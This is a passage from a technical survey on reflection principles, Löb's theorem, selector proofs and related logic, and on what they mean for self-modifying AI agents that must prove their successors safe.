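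PA proves every instance of the soundness schema for each of its finite fragments, so a parent that reasons in PA can give blanket trust to a successor that reasons in IΣ₁₀₀. That successor can't give the same trust to an agent that reasons in IΣ₉₉. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved that adding the full soundness schema for a certain weak base theory to that theory yields all of PA. Every IΣₙ includes this base theory, so if IΣ₁₀₀ proved the full schema for IΣ₉₉, it would also prove the schema for the base theory, and therefore all of PA. This is impossible because IΣ₁₀₀ is finitely axiomatisable and PA is not.

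IΣ₁₀₀ proves the soundness schema of IΣ₉₉ for formulas up to a certain complexity. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* restates Daniel Leivant's result that the theories IΣₙ correspond closely to soundness schemas restricted in this way. In particular, IΣ₁₀₀ proves that IΣ₉₉ is consistent, which is enough for a goal like "never do X". For such a goal there can be a line of 101 agents, starting with PA, then IΣ₁₀₀, IΣ₉₉ and so on down to IΣ₁.

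The designers can make the line of successors as long as they like by having the first agent pick a large enough n, such as 1,000,000, for its successor's theory IΣₙ. But it has to pick some n, for the same reason that an agent with ZFC cannot let its helper choose the finite fragment. The line may have to end earlier for more complex goals, because the agents near its end cannot prove soundness for formulas complex enough to express the goal.

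### How much weaker the successor has to be

An agent that reasons in IΣ₁₀₀ cannot give blanket trust to IΣ₉₉, even though IΣ₉₉ is weaker. This follows from the unboundedness theorem in Kreisel and Lévy's *Reflection principles and their use for establishing the complexity of axiomatic systems* (1968). The theorem implies that adding finitely many sentences to a theory T, in the same language, never produces a consistent theory that proves the full soundness schema of T.

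To prove this, let φ be the conjunction of the added sentences, and suppose that T + φ proves every instance of T's soundness schema. One instance is "if T proves not-φ, then not-φ". Since T + φ proves φ, it also proves that T does not prove not-φ, which is equivalent to T + φ being consistent. So T + φ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

(The theorem is about T plus finitely many sentences, and not about finitely axiomatised theories, because PA has no consistent extension in its own language that is finitely axiomatisable. *Some Problems in Logic* (2019) gives a proof of this due to Saul Kripke.)

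So a parent needs infinitely many more axioms than its successor to trust everything the successor proves. Adding the single axiom Con(T) to T is enough to prove that T is sound for universal sentences, but by the unboundedness theorem it is not enough to prove the full schema.

Even infinitely many extra axioms may not be enough if they are too simple. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) uses a version of the theorem that takes complexity into account. If the parent has T plus every true sentence of the form "this program never stops", it still cannot prove the schema "if T proves that a program stops, then it stops". A proof would use only finitely many of the added axioms, and we could turn it, as before, into a proof that T with those axioms is consistent. *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) derives an analogous result for theories that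 also have variables for sets of numbers.

The restriction to the same language matters. ACA₀ is the finitely axiomatised counterpart of PA with variables for sets of numbers. It becomes much stronger with one more axiom, which guarantees that certain complicated sets exist. One of these is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, so the new theory can prove PA's full soundness schema. A parent with this theory could give blanket trust to a successor with PA, but again not to a copy of itself.

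### Whether the line of successors must end

The descent through the tower ends because ordinals number the stages, but other sequences of theories might go on for ever. Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that there is, and that the theories in it can even be sound. However, as Łełyk and Walsh record, the three also found that for any computable sequence of consistent extensions of PA, PA does not prove that every theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next.

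Pakhomov and Walsh give a short proof of the negative result for a base theory weaker than PA, and the proof also works for PA. Let D be the sentence "there is a computable sequence of extensions of PA such that the first is consistent, each proves the next consistent, and PA proves that each proves the next consistent". We reason in PA + D. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be such a sequence. If we drop T₀, the remaining sequence also meets the conditions in D, and T₀ proves that it does, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and gets the rest from PA. So T₀ proves D. Since T₀ is consistent and includes PA, PA + D is consistent. We have proved this in PA + D, so by Gödel's second theorem PA + D is inconsistent, and D is false.

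Agents also can't avoid the problem by proving each other's consistency in a circle. Suppose T proves Con(T′) and T′ proves Con(T). If T were inconsistent, T′ would prove this by checking the contradiction, and since T′ also proves Con(T), it would be inconsistent too. This argument can be formalised in T, so T, which proves Con(T′), also proves Con(T). Łełyk and Walsh point out that the same reasoning excludes longer circles.

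Fallenstein and Paul Christiano constructed an infinite sequence with tiling agents in mind (the name for agents that approve successors similar to themselves) at a workshop in December 2013. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA plus one axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Con(Tₙ₊₁)

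Suppose ZFC is consistent. Then for each particular n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). PA cannot prove that no n codes such a proof, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

To show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein first argues in ZFC that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axiom of Tₙ is then trivial, so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA. Hence Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.

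If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this by checking the contradiction. By the argument just given, ZFC would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both Con(Tₙ₊₁) and its negation. Every extra axiom is therefore true, and so all the theories are sound.

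The theories in Fallenstein's sequence still get weaker, since each proves the consistency of the next, which the next one cannot prove. But logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and this ordinal never rises along the sequence. It can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the successors have theories of the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectures that it never falls at all.

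However, an agent with Tₙ knows only that its successor's theory is consistent, so it can rely on its successor only for universal sentences, such as "the world is never destroyed". For more demanding goals we would want each theory to prove more about the next. Pakhomov and Walsh found where this stops being possible:

| What each theory proves about the next | Is there an infinite computable sequence? | A goal of this form |
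| --- | --- | --- |
| Soundness for Π₁ sentences | Yes, of sound theories | The successor never does X |
| Soundness for Π₂ sentences | Yes, of sound theories | The successor answers every request eventually |
| Soundness for Π₃ sentences | No, if the first theory is Π₃-sound | For every kind of error, there is a time after which it never recurs |

For the Π₂ case, Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a sequence of theories, each with a false axiom that includes the statement that IΣ₂ proves something false. Łełyk and Walsh later avoided this with a sequence in which each theory adds to a sound base theory only the true statement that the next theory is Π₂-sound.

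The negative result for Π₃ sentences does not depend on what PA can prove about the sequence. A Π₃-sound theory is consistent with every true Π₂ sentence, and "each theory in the sequence proves that the next is Π₃-sound" is a Π₂ sentence. If that sentence is true, it is therefore consistent with the first theory, and the argument about dropping the first theory works without a proof in PA. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states the theorem in terms of Σ₂ sentences, which is equivalent. "From some time on, the new program always does better than the old one would have done" is a Σ₂ sentence, and it is a natural requirement for a self-modification. However, an agent with a particular goal needs only some instances of the schema, and the theorem does not rule those out.

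Albert Visser had constructed a computable sequence in 1988 in which each theory proves every instance of the soundness schema of the next, and the sequence in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper has this property too. The theories in both are consistent but unsound. By the result about Π₃ sentences this is unavoidable. In an infinite computable sequence, either the theories are unsound or some of them do not prove the full soundness schema of the next. If each agent is a program that writes its successor without outside input, the sequence of their theories is computable, so such agents face this choice. (Non-computable sequences are less restricted. Łełyk and Walsh construct some in which each theory proves a strong form of soundness for the next, although the answer depends on how the theories describe the sequence.)

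All the known infinite sequences rely on self-reference or similar tricks. Descents through theories that mathematicians use for other reasons always seem to end, which Pakhomov and Walsh describe as an empirical observation. They prove something close to it for theories that extend ACA₀. No infinite sequence of these theories, computable or not, exists in which every theory is sound for sentences of the form "every set of numbers has a certain arithmetical property" and proves that the next theory is sound for them too. A designer who insists on ordinary theories and strong guarantees should therefore expect a finite line of successors.

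### Demanding a proof with every modification

Critics have objected that an agent could demand a proof of safety with every proposed modification. It would then reject some modifications that are safe but not provably so, which seems a small loss. The agent also chooses what to propose, so it could, for example, propose a decision procedure simple enough to analyse by sorting the states of the world into finitely many groups and listing every possible transition between them. Engineers already verify fairly complex programs with such methods.

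Defenders of the research reply that the problem begins with this demand. People find the rule reassuring because they believe that a modification with a proof of safety is in fact safe. The agent has to reason the same way about its successor, which will also follow the rule, and to do so it needs the soundness schema. The difficulty therefore arises even when the proposed successor is an exact copy of the agent, and it has nothing to do with safe modifications that lack proofs.

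The critics are right about many useful modifications. An agent that wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one can prove that both give the same output for every input. This proof is enough if the agent only has to show that the new program does at least as well as the old one, and the difference in speed does no harm. The agent does not need to judge whether its own theory is sound.

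This becomes harder when the new program will design others. To approve it by analysing code, the agent would have to analyse programs that nobody has written yet, some perhaps based on principles it does not understand. The defenders think the agent can rely only on a general argument, that each program will be safe because its predecessor accepted nothing without a proof, and this argument again requires soundness.

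The critics also asked for a concrete example, and noted that Löb's theorem does not seem to obstruct human reasoning. The defenders could offer only toy models, since nobody knew how to write down a self-improving AI that acts in the real world. They accepted the point about human reasoning, but doubted that such reasoning could provide enough confidence over a long series of rewrites.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not expect the difficulty to block the development of AI. They treat it as a fault in the most straightforward formal model of a self-modifying agent, and their paper offers partial workarounds.

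## The view that checking each proof is enough

A parent that reads its successor's proofs can let the successor keep all of the parent's own axioms. For any particular number m and any sentence φ, PA proves

if m codes a proof of φ in PA, then φ.

This holds whether or not m codes a proof of φ. If it does, PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA can establish this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. Logicians call this fact explicit reflection, and it holds for every theory that can carry out the calculation. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, traces it to Gödel's 1938 lecture. The text appeared only in 1995, after Artemov and Strassen had found the fact independently.

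Löb's theorem concerns a different statement, "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is equivalent to "for every x, if x codes a proof of φ, then φ". PA proves this statement only if it proves φ. So PA proves the case for each m, but usually not the sentence that covers all the cases.

The machine with the button needs only one case. If the helper sends the proof itself instead of just a signal, the machine checks it and concludes A. The helper can use the machine's full theory and can build helpers that use the same theory, so the axioms need not get weaker from one generation to the next.

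In *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification*, Artemov (1998) recommended this mechanism for programs that prove theorems. He wanted to avoid what he called the reflection tower, in which each theory must be verified in a stronger one. He went further in later papers, arguing that PA can prove its own consistency by treating derivations one at a time.

### Selector proofs

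Artemov starts from how mathematicians prove schemas. One example is complete induction, the principle that if a number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. PA has no single sentence that states this for all properties. The textbook proof takes an arbitrary formula ψ and applies ordinary induction to "every number below x satisfies ψ". This recipe produces a different PA proof for each ψ, and it is easy to see that the recipe always works.

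Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, turns this practice into a definition. Let F₀, F₁, F₂, … be a sequence of sentences that a program can list. A selector proof of the sequence in a theory T has two parts:

- The selector is a program s that, given n, outputs a proof of Fₙ in T.
- The verifier is a single proof in T of the sentence "for every x, s(x) codes a proof in T of Fₓ".

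Artemov requires the selector to be primitive recursive. Roughly, this means that the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before the loop starts, so the selector always stops. Both parts of a selector proof are finite, so a program can check it just as it checks an ordinary proof.

A selector proof never yields a new theorem. For any particular n, the verifier gives a proof in T that s(n) codes a proof of Fₙ. Explicit reflection then gives a proof of Fₙ in T, so Fₙ was already a theorem of T.

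The tower of theories is a simple example. It starts with PA, and each later stage adds the consistency statement of the stage before it. PA^ω is the union of all the stages. Any derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it already belongs to some stage n. The consistency of stage n is an axiom of PA^ω, and it implies that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. A selector can find n and write out this argument. In 2021 Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with this argument as a proof in PA^ω that PA^ω is consistent. Artemov answered that it is a perfectly good selector proof, although PA^ω does not prove the sentence Con(PA^ω).

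### How PA certifies its own derivations

PA has no consistency statements among its axioms, so Artemov's selector for PA uses the partial truth definitions Trₙ. Given a derivation D in PA, it does the following:

1. It joins all the formulas in D into one long conjunction and calculates an n large enough for Trₙ to cover it.
2. It writes a PA proof of the conjunction. This is easy, because D already contains a proof of each of its lines.
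3. It writes a PA proof that the conjunction is true in the sense of Trₙ.
4. It writes a PA proof that 0 = 1 is not true in that sense.
5. It concludes that 0 = 1 is not one of the lines of D.

PA can follow the reasoning that shows this procedure always succeeds. It therefore proves

for every x, s(x) codes a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

Mostowski showed that PA proves each of its finite fragments consistent. Artemov has, in effect, turned Mostowski's proof into a program that PA can verify.

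None of this contradicts Gödel, because the sentence PA proves is weaker than Con(PA). Artemov argues that Con(PA) is too strong a statement of PA's consistency. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) fails in some nonstandard models, but only because an extra "number" counts as a proof of 0 = 1, and no extra number codes a real, finite derivation. In *Forward*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics (FOM) mailing list, Artemov (2019) compares treating such a number as a counterexample to PA's consistency with treating i as a counterexample to the claim that x² + 1 has no real root. On this view, the consistency of PA is the schema "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and so on, and PA has a selector proof of that schema.

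Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that no logical barrier prevents a formal system from verifying its own derivations, and that the remaining problems of safe AI lie in engineering, alignment and formal verification. He writes that trusting PA used to mean trusting infinitely many derivations and now means checking one finite certificate. The 2024 paper argued that a theory can serve as a fixed "trusted core", so that nobody has to move to ever stronger theories. If this is right, a parent agent could vouch for an exact copy of itself.

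### Compact proofs

Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov in 2019 which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem does rule out. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) answered the question. A selector proof in PA is compact if all the proofs the selector produces stay inside one finite fragment of PA, and PA proves that they do. Gadsby proves that a schema F(0), F(1), F(2), … has a compact selector proof in PA exactly when PA proves the single sentence "for every x, F(x)".

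If the selector proof is compact, PA proves "for every x, W proves F(x)". Because W is a finite fragment, PA also proves the soundness schema of W, and so proves "for every x, F(x)". Conversely, a proof of "for every x, F(x)" uses only finitely many axioms. If W consists of those axioms, the selector can produce a proof of F(n) in W by adding one step that substitutes n for x.

So among selector proofs of PA's consistency, Gödel's theorem rules out only the compact ones. Artemov's proof is not compact, because more complex derivations require a higher Trₙ and induction for more complex formulas. The lemma also holds for ZFC, and agrees with the earlier finding that a machine reasoning in ZFC has to fix its helper's finite fragment in advance.

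### Goodstein sequences

Consistency is an unusual property, but PA also proves every instance of some ordinary facts about numbers without proving the general statement. The best-known example concerns Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. To get the next term, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue.

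Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 100 million digits.

We can prove that every such sequence ends by replacing the base in each term with the ordinal ω. The term 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω. The term 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. A strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals must be finite, so the terms eventually reach 0.

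For any given starting number, the argument needs induction only up to some fixed tower of powers of ω, and PA proves induction up to each such tower. Larger starting numbers require taller towers, whose proofs use induction axioms for more complex formulas. No finite fragment of PA is enough for all of them. PA does not prove "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0", but as Gadsby notes, it has a selector proof of the cases. Given m, the selector computes the height of the tower needed for the sequence from m, constructs the PA proof for that height, and derives that the sequence reaches 0.

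Suppose that a successor answers request number m only after it has computed the whole Goodstein sequence that starts at m. A parent that reasons in PA can wait for a request and then prove that the successor will answer it, with a proof far shorter than the computation. But before the successor starts work, the parent cannot prove that the successor will answer every request.

Selector proofs reach only slightly beyond ordinary provability here. Gadsby considers a function F that eventually outgrows every function PA can prove to have a value for all inputs. PA has a selector proof that F(x) always has a value, but none that F(F(x)) does.

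### A selector that works for any theory

The consistency schema has a much simpler selector than the one with truth definitions. Given x, this selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1.

- If x does not, the selector writes out this check as a PA proof.
- If x does, the selector copies the proof of 0 = 1 and adds a few lines that derive "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" from it. This is possible because everything follows from a contradiction.

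PA easily proves that one of the two cases always applies and that the output is always a valid proof. But the argument has nothing to do with whether PA is consistent. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out on the FOM list that a weak fragment of PA proves the same thing about the inconsistent theory formed by adding the axiom 0 = 1 to PA. The fragment proves that, for every x, this theory proves that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

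Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) uses this simple selector to extend the result to every theory with mechanically listed axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic, including ZF. Grobner presents it as a soft version of Pavel Pudlák's 1986 theorem about the lengths of consistency proofs and does not regard it as a challenge to Gödel. In his terms, a theory can have a single algorithm that proves every case, and can verify that algorithm, without having a single sentence that states the general fact.

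(Artemov's 2026 survey describes Grobner's selectors as extracting the finite set of axioms that each derivation uses. The selector in Grobner's proof does not do this, but one that Artemov himself sketched for ZF in 2024 does. Given a derivation in ZF, it forms the conjunction of all the formulas in it and writes out ZF's proof that this conjunction is consistent.)

A general theorem explains why the simple selector works. Let F(x) be a property that a program can check for each number x. Gadsby shows that "for every x, T proves F(x)" is provably equivalent to

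if Con(T), then F(x) for every x.

Suppose first that T proves every case and is consistent. If F(x) were false for some x, T would prove its negation by calculation, contradicting T's consistency. For the other direction, suppose the displayed sentence holds, and take any x. If F(x) is true, T proves it by calculation. If F(x) is false, the displayed sentence implies that T is inconsistent, so T proves every sentence, including F(x).

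Now let F(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in W", for some theory W. Then T has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when T proves "Con(T) implies Con(W)", as Aleksandar Ignjatović had noted in 1994. If W is T itself, this becomes "Con(T) implies Con(T)", which every theory proves, whether or not it is consistent. So as far as the formal statement goes, a theory's selector proof of its own consistency contains no more information than a tautology.

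The same criterion limits what a parent can prove about a successor with more axioms. Suppose a sound theory T had a selector proof of the consistency of T + Con(T). Then T would prove "Con(T) implies Con(T + Con(T))", so T + Con(T) would prove its own consistency. This contradicts Gödel's theorem, so T has no such selector proof. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each reported this limit for T = PA to Artemov in February 2019.

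Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used selectors to show that if PA is consistent, so is PA with an extra axiom called slow consistency, a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA does not prove. A parent that reasons in PA can therefore have a selector proof of the consistency of a successor slightly stronger than itself. Gadsby suggests that selector proofs could be useful for obtaining other relative consistency results. Selector proofs about selector proofs do not establish anything more, because if T can verify a program that proves, for each x, that another program's output is a proof of F(x), then T already has an ordinary selector proof of the F(x).

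### The dispute over what counts as a consistency proof

Artemov rejects the simple selector. In the 2024 paper he grants that it proves the consistency schema but denies that it proves consistency, because its output for an x that did code a contradiction would be a "fake proof". He requires a selector to come from a meaningful ("contentual") mathematical argument that each derivation is free of contradiction. The formal version then serves only to certify that the argument used no assumptions beyond PA. He answers the charge that this brings in an informal judgement by pointing out that his opponents also need one to prefer Con(PA) to Rosser's version, which PA proves.

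The comparison with Rosser is fair, and it answers those who say that Artemov's standard is uniquely informal. Yet the two selectors are more alike than he suggests. His verifier proves that s(x) is a valid PA proof for every x. If some x did code a proof of 0 = 1, his selector too would produce a valid PA proof that x did not code one. At step 2 it would prove a conjunction that includes 0 = 1, and the remaining steps would work as before. His argument persuades human readers because they believe that PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. The 2024 paper concedes that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

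Most of these points came up on the FOM list in March and April 2019, after Artemov posted the first version of his proof, *The Provability of Consistency*. In *Forward*, Chow (2019) saw little new in the proof, because logicians had long known similar results about the finite fragments of ZF and PA.

Heck (2019), also in *Forward*, objects to the argument from nonstandard models on the grounds that such models matter to whether PA proves Con(PA), but not to what Con(PA) means. Con(PA) is a sentence about the ordinary numbers, and it is true exactly when PA is consistent. The Paris–Harrington theorem, a statement about colourings of finite sets, is also true of the ordinary numbers and false in some models of PA, yet nobody concludes that its usual formal version is a bad translation. Heck's objection seems right, and it applies equally to Goodstein's theorem.

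Timothy Chow also objected to Artemov's remark that a schema is provable by elementary means if each of its instances is. If someone proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by any method, each instance would have an elementary proof by calculation. By Artemov's remark, the whole conjecture would then have one too. Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, replied that he had not yet formulated a general principle, and that the method of proving the instances matters. Requiring a verifier answers Chow's objection, because the truth of the conjecture would guarantee that PA proves each instance, but not that PA proves that it proves them all.

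Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, at first doubted that PA could verify Artemov's procedure, reasoning that the procedure needs a different truth definition for each level of complexity and that PA cannot express Trₙ for variable n. But PA only has to describe the proofs in which these formulas occur, which it can do. About a week later Heck accepted that PA verifies the procedure, and turned to the objection about PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Heck had analysed a technical notion from his paper that he had rejected there as an account of consistency. Heck (2019), under the same title, replied that Artemov's preferred proof, once formalised, is a proof of that very notion.

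### Approving a successor before seeing its proofs

A machine that acts only on formal proof cannot settle this dispute on the basis of which selector is meaningful, because both verifiers prove sentences of the same form and the machine can draw the same conclusions from either.

The machine gains nothing from the certificate for a derivation it already has. It can read the finite list of formulas to check whether 0 = 1 appears, and if the last line is A, checking the proof lets it conclude A. A certificate would be useful only if it covered derivations that do not exist yet.

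Take again the parent with theory T and goal G, whose successor acts on proofs of b → G in T. For any particular m and b, the parent can prove

if m codes a proof of b → G, then b → G.

The agent can even prove that it can prove every one of these statements. But before it builds the successor, it needs the single sentence "for every m and every b, if m codes a proof of b → G, then b → G". This is a form of the soundness schema, and Löb's theorem applies to it as before.

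Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory S could avoid the problem by proving "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, S proves A(n)". Weaver showed that no consistent theory that includes PA and has mechanically listed axioms has this property. The proof uses the simple selector again. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". Then S proves "for every n, S proves A(n)", so if S had the property, it would also prove "for every n, A(n)", which is Con(S).

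A parent that needs to know in advance that every instance of the consistency schema is true needs Con(PA), even if the schema itself is called "consistency". The statement that every instance is true can be written as one sentence of arithmetic, because the instances are simple enough for a partial truth definition. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, shows that PA proves this sentence equivalent to Con(PA), although he draws a different conclusion from the result.

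Checking each proof is therefore enough only if the parent stays in control and blocks each action until it has read the successor's proof. This is an alternative to making successors weaker, but the parent has to keep running and be fast enough to read every proof. The parent could hand the checking to a separate program, but it would have to approve that program in advance, and to do so it would again have to know that everything provable in T is true.

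Designers could also relax the parent's rule so that the parent may act on a selector proof of all the cases. Weaver thinks it reasonable that a proof of "for every n, S proves A(n)" should permit whatever a proof of "for every n, A(n)" permits. People who believe that T is sound would see no added risk, since they already accept that every case T proves is true. Under this rule, the parent could approve a copy of itself.

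But the designers would have supplied the missing trust, and the parent would still have no proof that its goal will be met. It could act on the general statement but could not use it as a premise in other planning. If the designers allowed that too, by adding a rule that derives the general statement from a selector proof, T would become a stronger theory that proves Con(T), which is why Artemov insists that selector proofs include no such rule. With the rule added, the parent's copy would also reason in the stronger theory, and the parent would need to know whether that theory is sound.

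## The view that trust should be built into the axioms or the logic

The designers of a proof-demanding agent usually believe that its theory T is sound. T does not prove this, so they might build that belief into the agent. Logicians have tried to do this by adding axioms, rewording the axioms about the agent's successor, changing the logic, and weakening the arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applies.

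The simplest version is inconsistent. Self-reference lets us define a theory S that consists of T and the soundness schema of S, "if S proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, S then proves every φ, including 0 = 1.

### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

Adding the soundness schema of T is safer, because the new theory is sound if T is. Repeating the step gives the tower of theories T+α. Alan Turing studied an early tower of this kind in 1939. Each successor stage adds the consistency statement of the stage before it, and each limit stage combines all the earlier ones. He showed that every true sentence of universal form is provable in some version of stage ω + 1.

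The proof relies on the way we name the stages, so this result does less to overcome incompleteness than it seems to. A program has to list the axioms of each stage. Stage ω therefore needs a program that lists the stages before it, and many different programs do this. Let A be the sentence "every number passes a certain check". Turing's program lists stage 0, stage 1, stage 2 and so on, and tests the numbers in turn as it goes. If it finds a number that fails, it lists stage ω + 1 next.

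We now reason in stage ω + 1, which has the axiom "stage ω is consistent". Suppose some number fails the check. Then stage ω contains every axiom of stage ω + 1, including that consistency axiom. So stage ω proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This contradicts the axiom, so every number passes the check, and stage ω + 1 proves A.

The argument doesn't depend on what the check is. If A is true, the program lists exactly the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, as it should. If A is false, the definition is circular and the resulting theory is inconsistent. We can't tell which case holds without already knowing whether A is true.

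The logician Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that if the stages add soundness schemas instead of consistency statements, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage. His theorem also depends on choosing suitable names for the stages. So an agent considering a successor from far up the tower has to check the form of the axioms and also know that the program naming the stage describes an ordinal.

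Feferman and Kurt Schütte later studied progressions with this requirement, in which one may move to stage α only after an earlier stage has proved that α's notation describes an ordinal. These progressions no longer prove every truth. In the 1960s they independently calculated that the best-known one stops at an ordinal now called Γ₀.

### Whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness

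Feferman thought that people who accept a theory have already implicitly accepted its soundness, and that adding the schema only makes this explicit. Walter Dean discussed this view in 2015 as the "implicit commitment thesis" and argued that it conflicts with some respectable positions in the philosophy of mathematics.

One of these is finitism, which allows reasoning about particular numbers and calculations but not about the totality of numbers. William Tait argued that finitist methods coincide with those of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory much weaker than PA. But PRA together with its soundness schema proves everything that PA proves. So if accepting PRA committed finitists to its soundness, it would also commit them to PA, including induction for formulas they do not consider meaningful. Dean made the same point about people who accept PA because they think it contains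 all purely arithmetical reasoning.

Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza replied in 2019 with a weaker thesis. They hold that anyone who accepts T must accept a fixed core of further statements, such as that the axioms of T are true, but that whether one must also accept the soundness schema depends on one's reasons for accepting T. Someone can accept the core without the schema because the step from "all the axioms are true" to "all the theorems are true" needs an induction along proofs, for a formula that contains the word "true", and the finitist can refuse this induction.

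Mateusz Łełyk and Nicolai defended the stronger thesis in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment* (2022). They derive it from two assumptions, which are roughly these:

- If elementary reasoning shows that two theories have the same theorems, then accepting either one brings the same commitments.
- If elementary reasoning shows that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then accepting the theory commits one to "for every x, φ(x)".

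T proves "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" for each particular m and n. Adding these theorems to T as axioms does not change what is provable, so the enlarged theory has the same commitments as T. By the assumption about axioms, these commitments include the general statement for all m and n, which is the soundness schema.

The derivation depends almost entirely on the assumption about axioms. That assumption allows the step from every case to the general statement, which Löb's theorem shows cannot be carried out in T. A finitist who accepts only the individual cases, as they come up, has an obvious reason to reject the assumption.

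The thesis also concerns what people ought to accept, which does not determine whether an agent's program contains the schema. Designers who find the thesis convincing have a good reason to give the agent T+1 instead of T. The agent can then trust successors that use T, but Löb's theorem still prevents it from trusting a copy of itself.

### Inaccessible cardinals and Feferman's schema

In set theory, another way to add trust is to add an axiom about levels of the universe. If κ is an inaccessible cardinal, V_κ satisfies all of ZFC. So a parent that reasons in ZFC plus "there is an inaccessible cardinal" can prove that every theorem of a ZFC successor holds in V_κ. If the theorem is about natural numbers, the parent can conclude that it is true, because V_κ contains all the natural numbers.

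If the theorem is about all sets, this conclusion does not follow, because a sentence might hold in V_κ but be false in the universe. A cleverer argument would not help, because the parent has only one more axiom than its successor, and by Kreisel and Lévy's unboundedness theorem finitely many extra axioms never yield the full soundness schema.

Feferman proposed a different axiom in 1969, for use in category theory. Mathematicians in that field often want to treat one level as a universe of "small" sets and then transfer results about small sets to all sets. Feferman's theory adds to ZFC a name δ and a schema with one axiom for each formula φ:

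V_δ reflects φ.

The schema proves nothing new about sets, for the same reason that the earlier theory with the added name M doesn't. Any proof uses only finitely many of the added axioms, and ZFC already proves that some level V_β satisfies those.

Like that theory, Feferman's theory proves separately, for each axiom of ZFC, that it holds in V_δ, but does not prove the single statement "V_δ satisfies every axiom of ZFC". So when a ZFC successor proves φ, a parent with Feferman's theory cannot conclude that φ holds in V_δ. If it could, the schema would let it infer that φ is true.

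Suppose the parent has both Feferman's schema and the axiom that δ is inaccessible. If ZFC proves φ, then φ holds in V_δ because δ is inaccessible, and so φ is true because V_δ reflects it. This argument works for every φ, so the parent has the full soundness schema of ZFC and can give a ZFC successor blanket trust.

The combination is far stronger than either axiom alone. For any ordinal α below δ, δ is an inaccessible cardinal above α, so by the schema V_δ must also contain an inaccessible cardinal above α. There are therefore unboundedly many inaccessible cardinals below δ. The designers have to believe that all of these exist, and the parent still cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same axioms as itself.

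### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein found a way to let an agent trust an exact copy of itself, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe in their 2013 paper under the name parametric polymorphism. It changes what the agent has to prove about its successor. Let T_κ be the theory T with an additional name κ for some unknown natural number and, for every formula φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

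(The formula may contain other variables.) This is almost the soundness schema of T_κ itself, which would make T_κ inconsistent, except that κ goes down by one each time we use it.

If T is sound, we can show by induction that everything T_κ proves is true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the added axioms are trivially true, because each begins "if κ > 0". Now suppose the claim holds when κ is n. If T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. The added axioms assert exactly this when κ is n + 1, so they are true in that case too. Löb's theorem does not make T_κ inconsistent, because it applies only if T_κ proves "if T_κ proves φ, then φ", and T_κ proves this only under the condition κ > 0, which it cannot establish.

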